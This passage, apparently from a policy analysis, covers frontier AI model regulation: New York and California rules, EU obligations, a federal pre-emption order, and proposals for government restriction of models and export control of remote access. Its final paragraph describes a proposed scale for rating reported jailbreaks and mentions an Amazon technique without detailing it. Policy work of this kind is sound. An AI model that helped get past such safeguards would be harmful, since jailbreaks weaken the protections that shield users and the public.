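The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and left the decision about release with developers.

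California treats making a model available to outside users as deployment, so releasing Mythos Preview to selected partners probably required a public report. The six weeks of internal use before the announcement did not require one. Developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but normally only every three months, and the public has no right to see them. The main duties under EU law begin when a model enters the European market. According to PPC Land, the Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had access to Mythos through an agreement with Anthropic, two months before its enforcement powers began.

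The state laws may not last. Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that an executive order of December 2025 aims to discourage state regulation of AI and calls for a federal law to override state rules. The order cannot override a state law by itself, but an act of Congress could.

### Proposals that would change who decides

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, provided that the government discloses the restriction and courts can review it. Congress might also be able to overturn it. The center's article names two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. The center's proposal would give the government more secure authority than it had in June and make that authority harder to abuse. Courts and congressional committees can examine classified evidence in private, so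 the need for secrecy is a weak argument against all outside review.

A narrower bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let Commerce control remote access to technology already subject to export rules. It could settle much of the argument over whether using a model is an export, but it would not set how dangerous a model must be before the government intervenes. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use an existing category of export controls to publish a technical definition of the models that concern it. Every developer would then know whether its models were covered, without waiting for Congress.

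Officials also need a way to judge a reported jailbreak. Anthropic has proposed a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. The scale would be more credible if independent testers assigned the scores, because a developer has an incentive to rate jailbreaks of its own models as minor.
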